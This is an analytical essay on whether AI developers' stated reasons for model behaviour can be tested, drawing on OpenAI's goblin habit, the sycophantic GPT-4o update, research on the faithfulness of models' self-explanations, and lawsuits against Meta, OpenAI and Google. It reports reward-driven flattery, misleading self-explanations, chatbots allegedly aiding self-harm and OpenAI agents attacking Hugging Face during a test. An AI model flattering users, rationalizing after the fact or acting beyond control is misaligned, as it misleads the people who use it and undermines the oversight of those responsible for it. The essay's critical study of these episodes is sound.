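GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, used the words even more. This time OpenAI checked which users were seeing them. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creatures. The reward may have favored playfulness rather than creatures, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too. This would have made little difference in training, since a high score reinforces everything in the answer.

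A third of the goblin mentions still came from conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found that creature words had increased by nearly the same proportion in training answers written without the Nerdy prompt. It also found many creature words in the example answers for GPT-5.5, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

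This is good evidence that the habit spread, but weaker evidence of how it spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. One model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, as Nerdy's did, the habit mostly stayed under that prompt, with a gap of about 62 percentage points between it and the others. But after a model had learned the habit with no system prompt, further goblin training under other prompts left a gap of only about 5 points.

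OpenAI's reuse of old answers may therefore have mattered more than the Nerdy reward itself, at least if it reused them without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI does not say whether it did. The experiments are only suggestive, because Zhao and colleagues used much smaller models and taught the habit with examples rather than rewards.

People outside OpenAI had little chance of finding the cause. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports about an hour of tests on OpenAI's models, run before the company explained the behavior. GPT-5.5 was asked ten times for a creature beginning with G and answered "giraffe" every time. The post concluded that the results counted against the behavior being a side effect of reward training. That was a reasonable inference from the outputs, but OpenAI had the reward scores and could see which personality each user had chosen.

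OpenAI published its explanation only after outsiders noticed an odd instruction. In late April 2026, it posted the instructions for Codex on GitHub, including one that forbade GPT-5.5 to talk about goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Willison (2026) quoted the line on April 28. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* recounts that the company explained the instruction soon afterward. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the habit, so it used a prompt to suppress it. It had also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) reports that the fixes were incomplete.

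### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In its *Model Release Notes* for that day, the company described "subtle changes" to how the model responded and said it thought the updates made GPT-4o feel "more intuitive and effective". Users complained almost immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

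Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can come to exploit the quirks of the people who rate its answers, making the answers look better without being better. OpenAI found that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

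OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in training. Willison (2025) called this "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer account OpenAI published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In its longer account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the flattery worse.

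Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users given the old one. The users given the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it.

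OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and now says this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is less favorable to OpenAI than the company's own account. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure, but does not give that result. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy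 in the hands-on testing.

Both statements about sycophancy could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but described it differently in its test reports. The figure on daily use gave OpenAI a commercial motive to release the update, but the reporters do not show that the people who approved the release would have held it back without that motive.

### Causes and reasons

OpenAI's rewards caused the flattery, but nobody had a reason for it. A cause explains how a behavior came about, while a reason is something a person considered when making a decision. A bakery can have reasons for setting its oven temperature and for selling burnt loaves without having any reason for burning them. OpenAI likewise made several decisions in these two episodes and has given a reason for most of them.

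| Decision | OpenAI's reason | When it published the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the goblins alone in November 2025 | They did not look especially alarming. | April 29, 2026 |
| Retire Nerdy on March 17, 2026 | It wanted to simplify options and improve responses. | The same day |
| Forbid creature words in Codex | GPT-5.5 had a strange affinity for goblins. | April 29, 2026, after outsiders found the instruction |
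| Add a reward for users' ratings | A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. | May 2, 2025, after the withdrawal |
| Release the GPT-4o update | It would feel more intuitive and effective, and test users liked it. | The first part on April 25, 2025, the second on May 2 |
| Withdraw the update | It was too agreeable. | By April 29, 2025 |

OpenAI's reason for not acting on ChatGPT's mentions of goblins is a post hoc rationalization, because the company first published it five months later. The reason is also quite believable, since few people would find such mentions alarming. An internal note from November would show whether OpenAI had this reason at the time.

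The retirement of the Nerdy personality is a less clear case. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* for March 17 did not mention goblins, but in April the company described the retirement under the heading "The end of the goblins". Irrelevant mentions of goblins make a response worse, so the April account is closer to an elaboration of the earlier explanation than to a new reason. But OpenAI doesn't say when it traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward. If it already knew in March, it gave users who lost their favorite personality a true but uninformative explanation.

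OpenAI's reason for releasing the GPT-4o update is more credible because it came with an embarrassing admission about the testers. An agency could have made the same choice. In the census case, the Supreme Court thought it was reasonable for Ross to overrule the Census Bureau's experts. But he had discussed the Bureau's objections in his memo, whereas OpenAI's April 25 note mentioned no doubts.

Explanations of what caused a model's behavior can improve with time. OpenAI understood the goblins much better in April 2026 than in November 2025 because it had more data and had made more comparisons. It could test its explanation further by training a model without the Nerdy reward. But no experiment can recover what people were thinking when they decided to leave the goblins alone, and their memories become less reliable once they know how things turned out. Critics should therefore welcome a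 late explanation of a behavior's cause, but when a developer gives a late reason for a decision, they should ask for evidence that it had that reason at the time.

They should also notice when a company offers a cause in place of a reason. OpenAI did this, perhaps unintentionally, in its first post about the flattery. The post explained what had gone wrong in training but did not mention that people had considered testers' doubts and released the model anyway.

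### Asking the model

If a user asks ChatGPT why it mentions goblins, its answer cannot supply OpenAI's reasons. The model took no part in OpenAI's decisions and can only draw on what its training data or the conversation contains about them. It is also an unreliable source on its own behavior.

When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again with that answer as part of its input. *What Would Falsify It? (2026)* points out that nothing guarantees the new computation uses whatever produced the answer. The model may construct a plausible story from the answer alone, which is almost literally post hoc rationalization. *From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* adds that asking for an explanation may change how the model decides, so the explained answer may not be the one the user was curious about.

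Models also struggle to identify what would have changed their answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries (2025)* tested explanations of the form "I would have answered differently if this had been true". Without guidance, models proposed changes so large that they would obviously alter the answer, so users learned very little from them. Smaller changes were less likely to alter the answer.

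The best evidence that a model's explanations can reflect its actual reasons comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted how the first would answer a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. Seeing it eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also improved the predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

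But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, killing the men again. A user who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that the principle explained the choice.

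Self-explanations may well improve. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness (2026)* describes a method that changes a detail in a question, such as adding that an employee stayed late "secretly", and checks whether a change in the model's answer matches a change in its explanation. Researchers can use the result to train the model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations (2025)* examines whether models can learn to describe their internal mechanisms.

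Even perfectly accurate introspection by a model would not give the public OpenAI's reasons. It might reveal that a playful conversation made the word "goblin" more likely, but not why OpenAI left the goblins alone in November or released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Codex did help OpenAI find the cause of the goblins, but by comparing records of training answers and their scores rather than by introspection.

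### Reasons at the time of a decision

A developer cannot record contemporaneous reasons for this kind of behavior itself, because training produces it and nobody can foresee it. OpenAI could not have recorded a reason for ChatGPT's goblins in advance, and a court would not ask an agency for its reasons for an accident.

The argument fails for decisions, as OpenAI's release notes show. In August 2024 the company wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how an updated GPT-4o differed from the old one, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. But it still gave a reason for releasing the new version, which was that users tended to prefer it. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week. The version was meant to improve the length of responses, but OpenAI's monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags.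 OpenAI explained the withdrawal in one sentence that day, without saying what had caused the flags.

A better version of the argument is that separately justified changes can have a combined effect nobody chose, as happened with the April 2025 update. Much of a model's character probably develops this way. But somebody still has to approve the finished model and can give reasons based on tests of the whole model. On May 2 OpenAI promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch" and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

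A company's reasons for releasing a model are still too general to explain everything the model does. The company may release it because users prefer it overall, but that doesn't explain why the company tolerates a particular habit, which it may not know about yet.

### A duty that begins with knowledge

A duty to give reasons could therefore apply to any deliberate choice about training or release, such as adding a reward, and to the choice to keep an unintended behavior after learning about it. When employees report such a behavior to someone with the authority to change it, the developer would record the date, what it knew, what it decided to do for the time being, and why. It could add the cause after investigating.

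The November 2025 entry on the goblins could have been two lines long, with the 175% increase, a note that the word seemed harmless, and a request to check again before the next model. Such an entry might have helped OpenAI find the Nerdy reward before it started training GPT-5.5.

The flattery case has a more consequential example. After the withdrawal, OpenAI told users they now had an earlier version with "more balanced" behavior. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version OpenAI restored. They say OpenAI didn't go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. That may have been a sensible trade, but the remaining flattery was no longer just an accident of training, because OpenAI had decided to accept it. OpenAI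 did not mention wanting to keep those gains in either of its two accounts.

A company can also come to value a behavior that training produced. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back. OpenAI explains in *Retiring GPT‑4o and older models* that some paying users wanted more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Their feedback gave OpenAI a reason to offer warmth, whatever had first made GPT-4o warm. The company says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1, the model that other users then found overfamiliar.

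The same could happen with the refusal to say which political party is better. Suppose the company never made such a rule, but its graders happened to mark down answers that chose a party. Engineers notice the refusals in March and tell the executives, who decide to keep the refusals because an election is approaching. If critics complain in October, the company can truthfully say that nobody designed the refusal, but that explains only what the model did before March. Since then the company has had a reason for keeping the refusal, and it should have written that reason down.

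This duty would be hard to apply, partly because it is unclear when it would begin. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders began receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one else had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The tone team had doubts before the April release, and by April 27 the whole company knew. The duty could reasonably begin when someone with authority receives a report, but managers could then avoid it by discouraging such reports.

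Models also have so many habits that recording a decision about each one would make the important entries hard to find. A developer could limit the duty to behavior that might harm users or that conflicts with its published specification. The goblins would probably have fallen below that threshold in November. This limit would save a lot of paperwork, but the developer would miss some early signs that a reward is affecting conversations it was never meant to affect, and the next habit to spread this way might be harmful.

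The duty could also produce the invented reasons it is supposed to prevent. Someone who glances at a chart of goblin mentions and moves on to more urgent work may have no real reason for leaving the behavior alone. If the company's form requires one, that person will make one up, and its date will make it look contemporaneous. Developers should be free to write that they have seen a behavior and not yet decided what to do. If the same entry is still there a year later, after many complaints, readers can judge the delay for themselves.

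The hardest objection to answer is that a duty triggered by knowledge rewards ignorance. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, although its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. Under this duty, a developer without such a test would have less to explain than one that ran it and released the model anyway. Critics could reduce this advantage by expecting developers to test for whatever their own specifications discourage, and to justify any release made without such a test. That would have covered the flattery but not the goblins, because nobody had thought to write a rule about goblins.

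## Lawsuits over Meta's and OpenAI's chatbots as a test of stated reasons

OpenAI decided what to publish about the goblins and the flattery. Meta had less control over what the public learned about its chatbot rules, because Reuters obtained a leaked copy and reported on it in August 2025. A few months later, state lawyers released internal emails in which Meta's staff argued about chatbots and children. Such emails can help show whether a company's public reason was the real one, but outsiders seldom see them without a lawsuit.

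### The leaked standards

Meta's staff and contractors used a document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, to judge which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters report, which Global News carried, the document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", make up medical facts, or help someone argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* adds that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The standards therefore set out what Meta would tolerate, which could be far from what it wanted.

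Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was authentic, but removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

That statement is ambiguous. If someone wrote the examples by mistake and the approvers missed them among 200 pages, Meta as a company may never have had a reason for them. If the approvers read the examples and agreed, they presumably had a reason, and calling the examples errors only means that Meta has changed its mind. Because several departments approved the rulebook, an oversight is harder to believe than xAI's claim that one employee changed a prompt alone. But people sign long documents without reading every line, and a rulebook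 seldom records who argued for a sentence or why.

### What New Mexico obtained

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its social networks. By October 2025 his office was also demanding records about chatbots. Meta objected that this was "entirely infeasible" with two months left to gather evidence. Torrez won the dispute at a hearing in November, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

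In January 2026 the state filed some of the emails and messages it had obtained. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* summarizes the documents as showing that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved giving minors access to AI companions, chatbots that play a character, although safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. The Western Journal, relaying a report in The Guardian, quotes a January 2024 email in which Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, also wanted to block such characters.

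These messages weaken the claim of error, since senior staff had been discussing romantic chatbots and minors a year and a half before Reuters called. But they do not refute it, because the staff were arguing about which products to offer and to whom, and none of the reported messages shows who wrote the examples in the standards.

A summary of a February 2024 meeting contains the closest thing to a stated reason. Zuckerberg reportedly believed that the "narrative should be framed around" principles that included "choice and non-censorship". A lawyer for the state could compare this to Earl Comstock's search for the best rationale in the census case, because people who talk about framing a narrative are often thinking about how a decision will look. But Zuckerberg may have believed in choice and wanted his staff to say so, in which case the summary would be good evidence of a contemporaneous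 reason. The words come from someone else's notes, and the published quotation omits some of them.

Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents", an objection that is hard to assess without the rest of the file.

### The verdict and the order

The case went to trial in two phases, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A jury heard the state's claims under the Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, in February and March. Lee's *Trial against Meta in New Mexico highlights video depositions by top executives* (2026) reports that the state showed jurors recorded testimony from Zuckerberg and from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Meta's lawyer replied that the company "did not deceive anyone" and had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards,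 according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026).

The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that jurors determined Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms.

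In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard the second phase without a jury, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to add safeguards for children in New Mexico. One requirement, quoted by KSL NewsRadio, is that Meta prevent them from "engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions" with its chatbots. Meta has said it will appeal.

Torrez said that Meta chose profit over child safety. The jury's findings about what Meta knew and concealed give that claim some support, but a jury can find that a company deceived the public without deciding why its staff wrote a particular chatbot rule. The emails and Stone's statement are still the only public evidence on that question.

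The judge's order on chatbots also looks odd beside that statement. If Meta's policies had always forbidden romantic conversations with children, he was ordering the company to do what it already claimed to want. The order might still matter if the chatbots broke those policies. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that the state's expert witness, Damon McCoy, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time. The tests suggest that Meta was at least checking whether its rules worked, but how it responded to the results would be better evidence of how much it cared about those rules.

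Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objects to judges using public nuisance law, which deals with harms to a whole community, to redesign services that carry speech. The objection is to the remedy rather than the evidence. It would be stronger if a state sued over a chatbot's political rules, because officials could use the cost of a lawsuit to press a developer into changing its model's output about them.

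### Why discovery can test sincerity

In discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and send it written questions to answer under oath. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in depositions, and subpoena people outside the lawsuit, such as former employees. If a company refuses a request, a judge decides whether the material is relevant enough to justify the burden of producing it, and can penalize the company if it disobeys.

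Review on an administrative record is narrower because the agency itself assembles the record. If an official gave a false reason when making a decision, the record may contain nothing that contradicts it. The challengers in the census case needed internal papers that the government had left out.

Drafts can show that a rule stayed the same while its justification changed. Emails often date from before anyone expected a lawsuit, and colleagues may tell one another things they would not tell a reporter. In a deposition, a lawyer can show executives their own messages and ask follow-up questions. For example, a lawyer could ask Meta's chief ethicist whether anyone had pointed out the passage about children before the standards were approved. The answer would help show whether Meta had overlooked the passage or later changed its mind about it, which the text of the standards cannot show.

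Executives testifying under oath often do not remember what they thought two years earlier, or can plausibly claim not to. Their testimony is most useful when lawyers can check it against documents from the time.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In October their lawyers added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on suicide to keep users engaged. *News Alert* (2025), the lawyers' summary for reporters, describes this as a shift from alleging "reckless indifference" to alleging "intentional misconduct". OpenAI's reasons therefore matter much more to the case than they did at first.

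The Raines' lawyers rely on three dated versions of the rules, which they quote in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*:

| Date | OpenAI's instructions | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide. |
| May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give them crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation". | OpenAI dropped the refusal five days before it launched GPT-4o, a model it had designed to maximize engagement. |
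| February 12, 2025 | Try to prevent imminent harm, be supportive, and never quit the conversation. | OpenAI weakened its protections again by taking self-harm off its list of disallowed content. |

The texts partly support this account. OpenAI did replace an instruction to refuse with one to keep talking, but the 2022 version covered content that promotes or depicts self-harm, not every mention of suicide. A teenager who wrote that life felt meaningless would not clearly have been asking for such content.

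OpenAI also kept a prohibition on encouraging self-harm. According to TIME, the May 2024 version of the Model Spec said "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Do not encourage self-harm" as a separate rule in the February 2025 version. The Raines' lawyers acknowledge this prohibition in the complaint, but their summary for reporters says OpenAI downgraded it to an instruction to take care.

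If ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death, as his parents allege, it broke the written rule in force at the time. OpenAI's reasons for that rule would then not fully explain the model's conduct. The Raines' lawyers argue that the rules contradicted one another, because OpenAI told the model to stay in the conversation and assume good intentions, but also not to enable self-harm. This is plausible, but the instructions alone cannot prove how training on them affected GPT-4o.

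The lawyers also say that Adam went from a few dozen ChatGPT chats a day in January 2025 to 300 in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. They attribute the increase to the February revision. But OpenAI has said that it usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and Adam died two months after the revision, so the model he used may not have been trained on it yet. A worsening crisis could also have produced these figures.

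On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI offered another explanation, writing that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The Raines' lawyers cite test results that fit this. GPT-4o scored 100% on a category of self-harm questions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in longer conversations. If OpenAI knew of the problem before Adam died, it had to decide whether to leave the model in use, and internal emails could show when it knew and what it decided.

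### Was engagement the reason?

The Raines have only indirect evidence that OpenAI changed the rules to keep users engaged. The timing fits, and a company that earns money from users has an obvious motive to keep them talking. But a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. The instructions to encourage users to seek support and give them crisis resources fit that concern better than they fit a plan to keep people chatting.

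OpenAI did publish a reason for the February 2025 revision on the day it appeared. An update of that date to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes commitments to "customizability, transparency, and intellectual freedom", with guardrails to reduce the risk of real harm. This contemporaneous reason covers the revision as a whole but is too general to explain why OpenAI moved self-harm to a different part of the document. A message proposing the change, or a comment from a clinician who reviewed it, would be much more informative.

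OpenAI's defense in court does not fill that gap. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI has argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT contributed to any harm, and that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family quoted selected parts of his chats that "require more context". OpenAI could win with these arguments without explaining why it changed the rules, because a court deciding who is legally responsible need not settle every question about motive.

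No internal OpenAI documents from Raine appear to have become public by early December 2026, so the claim about engagement remains an allegation. A judge coordinated Raine with a dozen similar cases early in 2026, partly to deal with shared discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) notes that the cases then had to wait for a trial judge. In August the new judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the cases.

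Eight states made a related claim when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states treat some models' flattery as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to make them dependent. OpenAI maintains that the flattery in its April 2025 update was unintended. Discovery could test this by showing whether the people who approved the update discussed its effect on how often test users came back.

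### What discovery misses

Discovery requires a lawsuit, and a lawsuit usually requires someone who has suffered harm. OpenAI published its May 2024 instructions long before the Raines sued, and anyone could have asked about its reasons, but no private person could have compelled an answer. The company whose model declines to say which political party is better would probably never face discovery over that rule, because a refusal annoys people without injuring them. A state might sue if it thought the company's statement about users' trust was deceptive, but it would need some evidence of deception before seeing any internal papers.

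Even in a lawsuit, a company may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. This privilege could hide the reason outsiders are looking for. Meta's legal staff approved the chatbot standards, and OpenAI listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals of the February 2025 Model Spec. If the hypothetical company adopted its party rule mainly because its legal manager feared lawsuits, the manager's memo saying so might stay private, while the product manager's emails about trust would be disclosed. Discovery would then make the published reason look better supported than it was.

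Courts can also seal documents. OpenAI submitted Adam's chat transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity, and his family later chose to keep only a portion of them sealed. There are good reasons to protect a dead teenager's private conversations, but readers cannot judge whether the family or the company has quoted sealed transcripts fairly.

Settlements keep many disputes over motive from reaching a verdict. Meta settled with a large group of states in August 2026, the same month as the New Mexico order. A company that settles doesn't have to defend its reasons at trial, and material not filed in court usually stays private. Plaintiffs may reasonably prefer money and new safeguards now to an answer about motive in three years.

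The internal messages that become public have usually been selected by a lawyer who wants to win. New Mexico had no duty to publish messages that made Meta look careful, and OpenAI has no duty to publish messages that would help the Raines. English public authorities, by contrast, must volunteer evidence that hurts their own case. Anyone who relies on a quoted email should look for the rest of the thread and for what the recipients did next. Companies can also teach their staff not to put damaging statements in writing.

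### Leaks, whistleblowers and regulators

A leak is much faster than a lawsuit and does not require anyone to have suffered harm. Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept its standards confidential, but called such standards some of the best documentation of how AI systems can be expected to behave. The leaked rulebook showed the public what Meta allowed, in Meta's own words. It did not show who wanted the rule, and readers depended on Reuters to choose the passages.

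Whistleblowers can answer such questions about meetings they attended. But they may know only one team's side of a dispute, or resent a former employer. Discovery can make their accounts more reliable, because they testify under oath and the company can question them. New Mexico wanted testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claimed that the company's legal team had interfered with research on young users' safety. Meta argued that the testimony was irrelevant and would not consent to a subpoena, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*.

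Regulators can demand documents before they sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, 2026. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Bonta wanted to know how often the company had lost control of its agents.

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The case concerns how OpenAI tests models rather than what ChatGPT may say, but it also depends on whether a developer's public account matched what it did.

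Bonta says that the subpoena produced mostly public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those are poor sources for testing sincerity because they were written for outsiders. But according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators after disclosing only 27 publicly. The company may have found more incidents after it published its figure, or counted them differently. Dated internal reports would show which, and Bonta's office can now seek them through discovery.

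## Google's Communicate with Care and the effect of knowing that records will be read

Internal messages may reveal less about a company's reasons when the people writing them expect outsiders to read them. Google warned its employees for years that lawyers might go through their emails and chats. Judges in two antitrust cases, *Epic v. Google*, about the company's app store, and *United States v. Google*, about its search engine, later examined how employees had responded. Both cases concern competition rather than the behavior of AI models, but a duty to give reasons would put the people who write value rules in a similar position, because they would know that critics might use their words against them.

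### Careful words, copied lawyers and deleted chats

Google called its training on written communications Communicate with Care. In its 2020 complaint in the search case, the government accused Google of telling employees to avoid words such as "crush", "kill" and "block" when they wrote about competition, and never to say that Google had "market power". Such advice need not be dishonest, since an engineer who writes that a feature will kill a rival may only mean that the feature is better.

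Employees also copied lawyers into emails that did not ask for legal advice, apparently hoping to keep them confidential. *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024), by Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts testimony from Emily Garber, a Google lawyer, who called the practice "fake privilege". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that he had sometimes marked emails as privileged just to indicate that they were confidential.

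Google kept even fewer records of chats, which it deleted after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, announced in a 2008 memo that "off the record" would be the default setting, according to the Justice Department's closing slides (2024). He warned that anything employees wrote could be "misconstrued, or taken out of context".

Once Epic sued in August 2020, Google had to preserve relevant evidence, but it left each employee to decide which chats to keep. One of them, Margaret Lam, testified that she had "no idea" what was relevant. She had asked a colleague to turn off chat history because of "legal sensitivity". Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes many similar messages from the court filings, including one in which an employee wrote that "history is a liability". In another chat, Pichai asked to turn history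 off and, nine seconds later, apparently tried to delete the request. He testified that he did not recall why.

### What the judges did

Donato held a hearing on the chats before the trial. He found that Google could have turned chat history on for everyone with a duty to preserve evidence but chose not to, and that it intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. He ordered Google to pay the other side's legal fees on the issue. He also told the jury that it could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

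At the trial in late 2023, Donato considered making that inference mandatory. He questioned Walker, who had not investigated the problem, and called this the "most serious and disturbing evidence" of suppression he had seen in a decade as a judge. He still left the choice to the jurors and barred Epic from arguing about Google's conduct before August 2020. The jury unanimously found for Epic. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025).

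Nobody outside the jury knows whether the missing chats affected the verdict. The jurors had other grounds for treating Google's reasons as pretexts. Google gave a business justification for making developers use its payment system, but it exempted those who sold physical goods. It said its warnings about apps from outside its store were a security measure, but users had to click through the same long sequence of screens to install an app from Microsoft as to install one from an unknown website.

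In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024 but imposed no penalty for the deleted chats, because he could decide the case without them. But he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail, according to the Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*. Judge Leonie Brinkema took a similar approach in 2025 in a third case, about advertising technology.

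This restraint saves the court work, but it weakens the deterrent. The judge has no need to penalize the loss of evidence if what survives is strong, and if what survives is weak, the plaintiffs may struggle to show that they lost anything important.

### Google's defense

Google has denied mishandling evidence. In the filings that Edelman quotes, it argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the rules on electronic evidence do "not call for perfection". It had produced a huge number of emails, contracts and strategy documents. It called the idea that the lost chats would have helped Epic "rank speculation". Much of the conduct also dated from before the lawsuit, when Google was free to delete chats. Google has used some of these arguments again in a suit by advertisers, according to MLex's *Google opposes adverse inference in US advertisers' monopolization suit* (2025).

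The argument about timing is good, since a company has no general duty to keep every casual remark in case someone sues. But it does not excuse what Google did after August 2020. That October, Google told Donato it had taken all appropriate steps to preserve evidence, without mentioning that it was still deleting chats.

The charge of fake privilege may also be exaggerated. Proskauer, a law firm, describes a dispute in which a judge examined a random sample of 210 documents that Google had withheld from the government. Google dropped its privilege claim on 26 of them. The judge thought about three-quarters of the rest were clearly privileged, and that Google did not appear to have marked the others in bad faith. So most of the sampled claims were probably sound, although the sample is weak evidence about emails in which an executive used the label as Pichai did.

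Google also argued that chats about motive would not have mattered much, because an antitrust case depends on the effect of a company's conduct and not on its intent. Even if that is right in antitrust law, the argument would not help a developer accused of pretext, because that accusation is about motive.

### Three ways to prepare for a reader

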